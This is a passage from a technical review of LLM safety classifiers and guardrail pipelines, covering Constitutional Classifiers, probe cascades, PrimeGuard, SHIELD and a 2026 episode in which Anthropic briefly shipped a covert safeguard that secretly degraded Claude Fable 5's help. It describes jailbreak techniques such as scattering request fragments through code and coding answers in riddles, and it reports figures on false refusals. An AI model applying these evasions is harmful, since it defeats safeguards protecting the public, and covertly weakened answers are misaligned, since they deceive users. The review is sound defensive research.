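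Retrieval gives a classifier relevant material from past cases before it classifies a request. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) tested this on a moderation task with 934 risky items and 566 harmless ones. Retrieval raised recall from 95.7% to 98.8%, cutting misses from about 40 to 11. False positives rose from 6.4% to 7.1%, or about four more items. Overall, the classifier got better at telling risky items from harmless ones, with d′ rising from 3.2 to 3.7. Randomly chosen material lowered recall to 90.9%, so the benefit depends on finding relevant cases. There may be none for new kinds of attack, and an attacker who can add cases to the store could mislead the classifier.

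### Choosing a threshold

The simplest way to set the threshold is to start from the number of false flags a service can tolerate. Suppose the company with the programming assistant accepts one per 1,000 harmless requests. It runs the classifier on 10,000 ordinary requests that its staff have checked, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest. Ten false flags in 10,000 gives a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18% for the false-flag rate, so the company should check the threshold on a fresh sample. It then measures recall at that threshold, separately for plain harmful requests and for jailbreaks.

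A second method weighs costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful request through and W the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless one. Acting makes sense when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false flag, the classifier should act whenever p exceeds 1%.

This only works if the score is a true probability, and guard scores often aren't. *Safety-Flag* measures the average gap between a guard's confidence and how often it is right. The gap was 7.6 percentage points for Aegis and 17.8 for ShieldGemma, far too large for a cut-off of 1%. A high F1 does not guarantee accurate probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an F1 of 84.8 for WildGuard and 84.9 for the paper's own guard, but WildGuard's probabilities were further from the true labels than those of the paper's guard.

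The rarity of harm distorts the scores further. The odds of harm on the service are

odds on the service = odds on the test set × (service's ratio of harmful to harmless ÷ test set's ratio)

Suppose a score of 0.9 was accurate on a test set that was half harmful, so the odds that a request with that score was harmful were 9 to 1. On a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds become 9 × 1/999, and the probability that the request is harmful is about 0.9%. Under the cost rule above, the company shouldn't act on that score.

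A threshold that works for one set of requests can also fail on another. After training on WildGuardMix, ARBITER wrongly flagged 6.2% of the harmless prompts in that dataset, 5.2% in ToxicChat and 38.5% in AEGIS2.0. Part of the difference is probably because the datasets define harm differently. Deployers therefore shouldn't copy a threshold from a paper, and should recheck their own when their users or rules change.

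### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a guard for a much narrower range of harms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this guard, which was meant to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers were mainly concerned about the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. Making one of these weapons takes many steps, so occasionally getting an answer to one question is much less useful to an attacker.

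The process starts with a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to restrict. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The constitution for chemical weapons also lists harmless topics, such as school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. Sharma and colleagues found that including these topics is very important for keeping false refusals down.

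A model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every item on the list. Other steps translate and paraphrase them, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. Sharma and colleagues add harmless requests from contractors and fine-tune two classifiers on the combined data. This avoids the shortage of examples that Llama Guard had for self-harm, since developers can generate as many as they need. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new data. The classifiers can still miss attacks that the list omits or that the model doesn't generate.

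The input classifier reads the whole request before Claude answers. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code that would disguise the answer. The output classifier scores the answer after each token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

In a two-month test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break an early prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single jailbreak that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for practical use.

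On a sample of prompts from the test's participants, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with Claude's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% rate is low partly because participants had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers.

To make a usable version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the harmless list and based the classifiers on a smaller model. They also reset the input and output thresholds, trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the system could flag at most 5% of single questions, and at most 0.5 percentage points more multi-turn conversations than an unguarded model. On OR-Bench, the increase over an unguarded model could be at most 5 percentage points.

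This version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which wasn't statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry. The cost of computing rose by 23.7%.

Those jailbreaks were a fixed set, but in February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make the usable version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker wouldn't have. On the other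 hand, Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week, although it could do so in a real attack.

### Judging the request with the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a redesign prompted by two weaknesses in the earlier system. Attackers could get past the input classifier by splitting a harmful request into harmless pieces, scattering them through a long, innocent-looking text such as a body of code, and having Claude put them together. They could also get past the output classifier by having Claude write its answer in code words or riddles that sounded harmless.

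These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% when the questions were disguised with two of these tricks. The loss varies, so an attacker may find a disguise that reduces capability less.

The solution was an "exchange classifier", which scores the request, then keeps scoring as the answer appears, with the request still in its context. Code words look suspicious next to the message that defined them, and scattered pieces become recognisable once Claude starts to assemble them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their ordinary input classifier on the answer as well as the request, so they didn't have to train a new kind of model.

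Paid attackers tested four systems. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Screening cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
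| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate classifiers, but used 1.5 times as much compute. With so few discoveries, luck could explain some of the difference. At the separate classifiers' rate, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts is about four, and the chance of finding two or fewer is roughly one in five.

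### Cheap checks first

The last two systems in the table reduce the cost by screening in stages. A cheap first classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. A false flag at the first stage costs some computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first threshold can be low. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that goes on to the second, then

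average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In the third system, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The average is therefore 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for more than three quarters of that, so the next saving had to come from there.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on Claude's own activity. At token t, it calculates

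p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a long list of numbers taken from all the model's layers at that token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed h in order to write its answer, so the probe adds almost nothing. For a typical open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

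The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. This works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. On a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged would have gone through.

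Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to the single exchange classifier. Relative to separate input and output classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is based on two figures that aren't directly comparable. The first is an uncertain estimate of the increase in refusals, measured on 5,000 conversations in an earlier test. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

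Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a universal jailbreak. This is the best result of the four systems, but it rests on a single discovery. At the first system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and chance alone would reduce that to one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues had also changed the rewards and half of the questions since the first test. On the third system, paid participants had found no attack that worked on every question in full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with much effort and automated tools.

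A weak first stage is an obvious target, since an attack it classifies as harmless never reaches the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier set of probes that read only the request, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A probe of this kind caught jailbreaks about as well as a classifier 2% of the main model's size, but the attacks came from people trying to beat other classifiers, so the test wasn't adaptive.

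OpenAI also screens some of its products in stages, but the first stage checks for something different. According to Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, the first classifier for GPT-5 checks only whether the content is about biology, and a slower model then examines the content that is. A topic may be harder to disguise than an intention, but this approach also sends every harmless question from a biology student to the second stage.

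### The limits of judging the input alone

An input classifier has to predict from the request what the main model will write. This is usually easy for plain requests, but much harder when the harm depends on what the model does with the text, such as joining scattered pieces or decoding a message written in an agreed code. A larger classifier or more training data may help, but some of the evidence appears only once the model starts to answer.

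A deployer who can screen only the input could lower the threshold to catch more of these attacks, but would then wrongly flag more of the long files that programmers paste in. Long inputs are also a problem for a probe that averages over the whole input, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that such a probe did worse than even their smallest classifier. Taking the highest value of a running average worked better.

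Input screening is still worth having. It cut attack success from 14% to 2% in Sharma and colleagues' test, and the exchange classifier still checks the request before the answer starts. Blocking at that point means the user sees none of the answer, while a classifier that reads the answer as it appears may stop it too late. When Sharma and colleagues cut off answers where their output classifier would have acted, about 1.2% of jailbreak attempts had already produced harmful information.

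To check the exchange, the deployer also has to read the answer as the model generates it and be able to stop it partway. A company that rents its model can do this with a separate guard model, but not with a probe.

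## Classifying a request, then adding instructions to it

In a classify-then-augment pipeline, the classifier labels the request and the main model still writes the answer. Separating the two jobs makes sense because a model can recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, asked Mistral 7B to label harmful prompts from WildJailbreak's test set as safe or unsafe, and it labelled 84% of them correctly. When they gave it such prompts as ordinary requests, about half of its answers were unsafe. A pipeline classifies the request first and adds the result to the main model's input before it answers.

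### The pipeline as an algorithm

For a request x, the deployer's software takes these steps:

1. Compute a score g(x), where g is the classifier. If the score is below the threshold, send x to the main model unchanged and go to step 5.
2. Assign x a category c, such as fraud or self-harm.
3. Look up the stored instructions for c, or have a model write some for this request. Call the result a.
4. Have the main model answer the combined text: y = f(s, a ∥ x), where s is the system prompt and ∥ means joining two texts.
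5. If there is an output check, run it on y before the user sees anything.

Published systems vary these steps. Some assign a category directly, without a separate score, and others choose an addition for every request. A fixed safety prompt or soft prompt needs only the last two steps, because its addition never changes.

### PrimeGuard and the guardrail tax

In *PrimeGuard*, Manczak, Zemour and colleagues (2024) wanted models to obey a strict safety policy without giving worse answers to ordinary requests. They call this loss of helpfulness the "guardrail tax", after the "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when it is trained to be safe.

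Their pipeline runs two copies of one model and trains neither. The guard copy has the deployer's task instructions and 15 prohibitions, which cover fraud, malware and tailored financial advice, among other things. The main copy has only the task instructions. The guard copy reads each request and returns a risk level, a reason, and a tip for handling that particular request. The risk level determines what happens next:

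- For "no violation", the main copy receives the request with a tip that encourages a helpful answer.
- For "direct violation", it receives the request with a tip that encourages a polite refusal.
- For "potential violation", the guard copy reconsiders its assessment and writes the answer itself.

Manczak and colleagues wrote the policy and specified the kinds of worked examples the guard copy needed. The model then generated the examples, nine for routing and eight for reconsidering.

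They tested the pipeline on 1,741 harmful prompts, 614 of which had already jailbroken GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-4 also rated answers to 200 ordinary requests on a helpfulness scale of 1 to 5. One of the baselines, intention analysis, has the model state what the user wants before it answers. Each cell below gives the share of safe answers to harmful prompts, the average helpfulness score, and the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused.

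| Method | Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 60.8% / 4.17 / 0.8% | 48.9% / 3.99 / 0% | 76.2% / 3.88 / 12.0% |
| Policy in the system prompt | 77.2% / 4.14 / 0.8% | 75.0% / 3.93 / 7.2% | 76.5% / 3.94 / 12.0% |
| Self-reminder | 84.7% / 4.09 / 1.6% | 84.4% / 3.82 / 2.4% | 90.2% / 3.82 / 15.2% |
| Intention analysis | 97.1% / 4.05 / 0% | 97.8% / 3.57 / 6.4% | 97.9% / 3.19 / 48.0% |
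| PrimeGuard | 97.0% / 4.29 / 0% | 97.2% / 4.01 / 10.4% | 97.9% / 3.74 / 20.0% |

On Mixtral, PrimeGuard raised the share of safe answers from 61% to 97% and helpfulness from 4.17 to 4.29. Intention analysis was just as safe, but PrimeGuard's ordinary answers were better, by the widest margin on the two smaller models.

There is only weak evidence that PrimeGuard makes a model *more* helpful than no guardrail does. If scores typically vary by about a point from one request to the next, an average over 200 requests has a margin of error of about 0.14, which is more than the gain. The "no violation" route also encourages the model to be helpful, which the unguarded model wasn't told to be. A fairer baseline would include that encouragement with every request.

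False refusals depended heavily on the model. The reported counts imply that Manczak and colleagues used 125 safe prompts, so Mixtral's improvement from 0.8% to 0% is one fewer false refusal. On Mistral 7B, false refusals rose from none to 13.

Most of those 13 probably came from routing errors. When the researchers sent every request down the "potential violation" route, Mistral 7B wrongly refused only 5 safe prompts, and harmful answers fell from 48 to 32. But helpfulness also fell, from 4.01 to 3.50, so reconsidering every request brings back the guardrail tax. Replacing the tailored tips with one fixed sentence led to 22 false refusals and 59 harmful answers, so tailoring seems to help, although the counts are small.

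They also ran an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request based on the answers it gets. Over 50 requests, it succeeded on 100% against unguarded Mixtral, 68% with intention analysis and 8% with PrimeGuard (4 of 50, with a 95% interval of 3% to 19%). The attack wasn't designed with PrimeGuard in mind, though. On Mistral 7B, it succeeded 38% of the time with PrimeGuard, hardly better than the 40% with intention analysis.

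Every request needs two calls to a full-sized model. In 1% to 5% of cases, the guard copy's output is malformed and the software can't read the risk level. The deployer then has to decide whether to let those requests through. Manczak and colleagues found that the benefits shrink for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which are worse at following the guard's instructions and at writing them.

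### Instructions for each kind of harm

PrimeGuard writes a new tip for every request, but a deployer may prefer fixed instructions that its lawyers can read in advance. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) sets out rules for 45 categories of request to protect vision-language models. Because these models accept images as well as text, an attacker can hide harmful wording in a picture or split a request between the picture and the text.

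Ren and colleagues didn't train a classifier for the job, but used GPT-5-mini with a prompt that lists the categories. Each category has a "should do", a "should not do" and an action. For hacking, the model may teach good security practice but not supply exploits, and the action is "reframe", which redirects the user to safe information. For malware and terrorism, the action is "block". Only advice on government decisions gets "forward", which lets the model proceed. If a request fits several categories, the strictest action applies.

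SHIELD puts the rules and the action before the user's text and image, then sends everything to the main model. Even the "block" action is only an instruction to refuse, which the main model may not follow.

Ren and colleagues tested five models on 100 harmful requests from each of five collections. Each collection hides the harm in a different way. They sorted the responses into harmful answers, refusals, and "non-following" replies, which are meaningless or irrelevant. The table shows the rates without and with SHIELD, with the refusal rate calculated as what remains after the other two.

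| Model | Harmful answers | Non-following replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 68% → 56% | 17% → 16% | 15% → 28% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 71% → 52% | 9% → 9% | 20% → 39% |
| Qwen2 2B | 57% → 60% | 12% → 5% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5 8B | 63% → 61% | 12% → 5% | 25% → 34% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 6% → 12% | 73% → 36% | 21% → 52% |

Harmful answers rose for two of the five models with SHIELD, although the paper's abstract claims that it "consistently lowers" harmful answers and non-following replies. Llama, which mostly produced nonsense without SHIELD, refused more than half of the requests with it but also gave twice as many harmful answers.

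The results also differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On requests hidden by slight changes to an image, LLaVA 1.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 37% to 0%. On harmful instructions drawn as flowcharts, the LLaVA and Qwen models still gave harmful answers 80% to 96% of the time. On text rendered as a picture, SHIELD raised Qwen2's rate from 66% to 86%.

Ren and colleagues also tested one set of general safety rules for all categories. With these rules, LLaVA 1.5 gave harmful answers 54% of the time, compared with 56% with the full system. The category-specific rules without the actions did worse than no rules at all, at 71%. For Llama, both sets of rules led to 12% harmful answers, though the specific ones left fewer meaningless replies. Sorting requests into 45 categories therefore added little over a fixed paragraph. Any pipeline with category-specific instructions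 should be compared with a fixed paragraph, which needs no classifier.

The test included no harmless requests, so it doesn't support the claim that SHIELD preserves usefulness. The classifier also takes 2.65 seconds per request, or 1.23 seconds with a cheaper model, a delay that chat users would notice.

### Advice written by the guard model

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained a guard model called GuardAdvisor to label a request as harmful or harmless and explain why. The software puts the explanation before the request and sends both to the main model, which still follows its own rules about what to answer.

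GuardAdvisor also gives advice on two kinds of harmless request. One is text with typos, slang or odd spacing, which a model might misread. The other is a question that could lead a model to make something up. When a user asks for a live weather forecast, for example, the advice includes a reminder that the model can't look one up. Only a plainly harmless request goes through unchanged.

Huang and colleagues first trained the guard to imitate about 200,000 labelled requests from public collections, paired with explanations written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. The resulting guard was too cautious. It handled 97.8% of harmful test requests correctly but only 69.0% of harmless ones. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the guard tries several outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A judge model gave an output 1 point if the label was right and the explanation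 agreed with it, and 0 otherwise. An earlier keyword-matching method had let the guard score well by labelling a request harmful and then explaining why it was harmless.

With new kinds of harmless request in the second stage and a better balance of categories, the final guard correctly classified 86.0% of harmful and 95.1% of harmless requests. Its d′, a measure of how well it separates the two, rose only from 2.5 to 2.7, so most of the change was in how readily it flags requests. Some test labels may also be wrong, because the harmless set includes 1,725 prompts from WildGuardMix, the size of that collection's whole test set, including its harmful prompts.

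Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without GuardAdvisor's advice. On noisy requests, a judge preferred the advised answer 63% of the time and the original 34%. On requests that test honesty, the split was 69% to 28%. They also had GPT-4o write the advice. GPT-4o classified requests slightly more accurately than GuardAdvisor, but its advice made answers to noisy requests worse. The advised answers won 39% of comparisons and lost 59%.

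All of those comparisons used harmless requests. The main experiments don't measure how many harmful requests are answered despite the advice, or how many harmless ones are refused. The claim that advice reduces false refusals rests on two worked examples, a request for creative writing and a question about reproductive health. Both are plausible, but they can't show how often the method succeeds.

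The added delay is small when few requests need advice, because the main model can start answering while the guard reads the request and start again only if the guard has advice to add. The average response takes 2% to 3% longer if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and 8% to 10% longer if 1 in 10 is. These estimates vary only the share of harmful requests, but typos and slang also trigger advice and are probably far more common in real traffic.

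### Learning which instructions to add

A system can also be trained to choose among existing texts. In *Steering Frozen LLMs*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) prepared 90 system prompts and built CCLUB, a selection rule that learns from experience which prompt suits each kind of request. CCLUB has no threshold, so every request gets one of the 90 prompts.

CCLUB first sorts requests into 50 groups by topic and apparent risk, combining a numerical summary of the topic with hidden states from a small guard model that reflect the risk. Sorting by topic alone would be dangerous because it could put requests for a cake recipe and a bomb recipe in the same group, since their wording is similar.

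For each system prompt, CCLUB then computes

score = w × U + (1 − w) × S + e

where U and S are the predicted usefulness and safety of the answer, both between 0 and 1, and w is the weight the deployer gives to usefulness. The last term, e, is a bonus for uncertainty. CCLUB picks the prompt with the highest score. After the main model answers, one model rates the answer's usefulness, another rates its safety, and CCLUB updates its predictions.

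The predictions come from linear regression. If the list of numbers v describes a system prompt, then

U = v · θ and e = β × √(vᵀA⁻¹v)

where θ holds weights fitted to past usefulness ratings, A records which prompts CCLUB has tried, and β sets how much it experiments. S has its own weights, fitted to safety ratings. The bonus shrinks as CCLUB tries more prompts similar to v.

For example, when w = 0.5, a system prompt with U = 0.70, S = 0.80 and a bonus of 0.02 scores 0.77. A second prompt has U = 0.60 and S = 0.80, but its bonus is 0.10 because CCLUB has rarely tried it, so it scores 0.80 and CCLUB picks it. If the answers turn out as predicted, its bonus falls to 0.02 and its score to 0.72, and CCLUB goes back to the first prompt.

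Learning separately for 50 groups would be slow, so all groups share their results at first. CCLUB keeps one record of which groups respond alike in usefulness and another for safety. When the estimates for two groups differ by more than their combined uncertainty on either measure, CCLUB permanently removes the direct link between them. Cake requests and bomb requests may benefit from the same prompts for usefulness, but the difference in safety should eventually stop them from sharing results.

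Zhang and colleagues tested CCLUB with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 6,000 requests from two safety datasets. In the main comparison, it earned 5.0% more total reward than the next best method and 11.0% more than the best method that didn't group requests. The advantage may be smaller. In a further test with 50 groups and 5,000 requests, CCLUB earned 2,623.3, while a simple rule that usually picks the best-looking prompt but sometimes picks one at random earned 2,619.5. That difference is well within the margins of error. CCLUB did choose better prompts for new requests after training on past data.

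The reward combines usefulness and safety, so it doesn't show how often harmful requests succeed or harmless ones are refused. The guard model that helps group the requests is from the same family as the one that rates safety, and a jailbreak that fools both could lead CCLUB to learn that a bad system prompt works well. Experimenting on live requests gives some users worse answers while the rule is being learned, so Zhang and colleagues include a first stage that learns from past requests. They also warn that attackers could try to manipulate the learning.

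The four systems use training in different places:

| System | What chooses the addition | What the main model receives | Trained for the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeGuard | A second copy of the main model, with worked examples | A tip generated for the request | Nothing |
| SHIELD | GPT-5-mini, with a list of categories | Hand-written rules and an action | Nothing |
| GuardAdvisor | The guard model | An explanation from the guard model | The labels and the explanations |
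| CCLUB | A rule learned from rated answers | One of 90 prepared system prompts | The choice of prompt |

Only GuardAdvisor and CCLUB are learned augmentation. PrimeGuard and SHIELD both rely on general-purpose models that follow written instructions.

### Acting inside the model

A deployer who controls the main model's weights can change the model for flagged requests instead of changing the text. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used WildJailbreak's training data to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on or off. Unsafe answers on the test set fell from 50% to 3%, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test also fell. Applying the adapter at partial strength recovered some of the score but lost some of the safety. They therefore propose switching it on only when a classifier flags the request, so that the original model answers all other requests.

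Both parts of this design are trained. The classifier is a small network that takes as input the main model's hidden state at the last token of the request. It flagged 87% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 56% for Llama Guard, and both wrongly flagged about 1% of general-knowledge questions. A more complex classifier that used every token's hidden state flagged 95% of the harmful prompts but also wrongly flagged 15% of the questions. Hidden states from halfway through the model worked nearly as well as those from the end, so the system could classify a request before the model finishes processing it.

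Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the adapter and the classifier separately rather than together. If the model answered the harmful prompts the classifier missed as badly as it answered the others, about 9% of harmful prompts would still get an unsafe answer. Exam questions are also an easy test of false flags, and WildJailbreak's harmless prompts written like jailbreaks would have been much harder.

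Another design checks the main model's hidden states and changes them if necessary. The software writes several safe variants of a request and compares the hidden state for the original with those for the variants. If they differ too much, the software shifts the hidden state towards refusal for a malicious request, or towards a helpful answer for a harmless request on a sensitive subject. The variants require extra computation, and the deployer needs full access to the model.

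The case for altering requests is stronger for image generators, because users often want a picture that a small change would make acceptable. Alibaba's *InGuard* (2026) describes a system that grades each prompt as unsafe, risky or benign, using the numerical representation that the generator computes from the text. The system blocks unsafe prompts and leaves benign ones unchanged. For risky prompts, it shifts the representation of the risky words towards safe content, then generates the picture. Another detector checks the half-finished image and stops generation if the change wasn't enough.

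On five image models, 97.9% to 98.8% of results were safe. The system disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than a conventional set-up with separate classifiers for the prompt and the finished image. Alibaba's team built both the system and the test prompts. Without any guardrail, 23% to 70% of the pornographic prompts produced no image that an annotating model flagged as risky, so the guardrail may not account for all of the safety rate. A safe picture may also differ from what the user wanted.

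### How a pipeline fails

If the classifier misses a harmful request, the main model gets no added instructions. With Llama Guard as the classifier, 44% of the harmful prompts in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' test would have reached the main model without them. A fixed safety prompt avoids this problem because it accompanies every request. A deployer could combine a short general prompt with a pipeline that adds more instructions when needed, but the general prompt would still cause false refusals.

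If the classifier picks the wrong category, the instructions may be useless or misleading. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to persuade a friend to put on a screen protector the wrong way round. GPT-5-mini classified this as fraud, so the main model received instructions to teach awareness of scams. Suppose SHIELD mistook the Python in "How do I kill a Python process?" for a snake and classified the question under animal-related crimes. The rules for that category are to discuss animal rights and give no poaching instructions. A capable model would probably ignore them and explain the command, but a weak one might discuss animal rights instead.

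Even the right instructions may have no effect. SHIELD's poor results on flowcharts could mean that its classifier, GPT-5-mini, failed to detect the harm, or that the main models gave harmful answers despite the warning. Switching classifiers changed the rate of harmful answers by at most one percentage point on the two models tested. This makes the second explanation more likely, unless both classifiers missed the same requests.

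If the deployer makes the addition harder to ignore, the main model also becomes less able to correct a false flag. In *Safe Transformer*, an extreme case, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) inserted a "safety bit" halfway through a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A small classifier inside the model reads the request and sets the bit to 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. They trained the model on pairs of examples with the same harmless request, one with the bit at 1 and a helpful answer, the other with the bit at 0 and a stock refusal. Only the bit differed between the two inputs, so the model learned to answer or refuse based on the bit.

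They then tested the model on XSTest:

| Setting | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit always at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit always at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the classifier | 32.8% | 99.5% |

If the classifier had always set the bit correctly, the model would have answered 95.2% of the safe prompts and refused every unsafe one. Classifier errors caused nearly all of the false refusals, including a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process. With ordinary added text, the main model might have answered some of these prompts anyway, but Feng and colleagues had trained it to refuse whenever the bit was 0.

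The classifier had separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on its own test data. Its safe training prompts came from a collection of everyday instructions, and its unsafe ones from a safety dataset. It could therefore do well by detecting alarming words, which are rare in everyday instructions but common in XSTest's safe prompts. Feng and colleagues likewise blame the narrow training data.

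The same system looked excellent in tests that used only harmful requests. The average attack success rate across three collections and four styles of attack fell from 24.1% to 2.2%. For one collection, however, the success rate of attacks that added a suffix was still about 20%, compared with 5.8% for a version of the model with only ordinary fine-tuning. Inserting the bit also damaged answers unrelated to safety, as accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 36.1% to 24.0%.

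As in this experiment, a deployer can run any pipeline on a test set with the correct labels in place of the classifier's verdicts, to see how many errors would remain with a perfect classifier. If the main model still answers harmful requests, a better classifier won't fix those errors, and the instructions or the main model need work.

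## Deployed systems that change a flagged request, and what users are told

By August 2025, Anthropic was using a classify-then-augment pipeline, which its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls "response steering". Several specially prompted or fine-tuned Claude models act as classifiers, each checking for a particular kind of harm. If one detects a possible attempt to make spam or malware, for example, the software can add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the reply. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from replying.

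The post gives no error rates. To judge response steering, an outsider would need to know how many harmful and harmless requests the classifiers flag, and how Claude answers each kind once the instructions are added. Anthropic's figures for Constitutional Classifiers are not a substitute, because those classifiers block requests about a few kinds of weapon and don't depend on Claude following a warning. The post also doesn't give the wording of the instructions or mention any notice to users.

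### A hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (here, extracting a model's abilities at scale to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

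The system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards, also described a different kind of safeguard for requests to help with frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but the software would make it less effective without the user knowing. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack its safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

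The card listed three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors shift its hidden states in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning can produce a small add-on to the model, like Chrabąszcz and colleagues' adapter. Anthropic didn't specify which of these it used, or how.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. According to Anthropic, the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without the safeguard. This finding concerns the model's welfare and doesn't show that answers on other subjects were unaffected.

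Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The revised card omits this estimate, but the blogger thezvi quotes it from the original in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The effect on those few customers may have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the altered requests, the safeguard would have changed at least 30% of their traffic (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI laboratories probably send more than average, which would lower that share.

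### The reversal

Objections began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic dropped the hidden version late on the evening after the launch. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

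According to the revised card, Anthropic's own apps send the flagged request to the newest Opus model and tell the user which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a category that gives the reason, but developers can opt in to automatic fallback.

An attacker whose request falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 gains nothing new, because anyone could already use Opus 4.8 directly. Opus may still give a harmful answer, but Fable 5 has not added to the danger. This argument holds only if the fallback model is otherwise available to the public.

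### The case for hiding a safeguard

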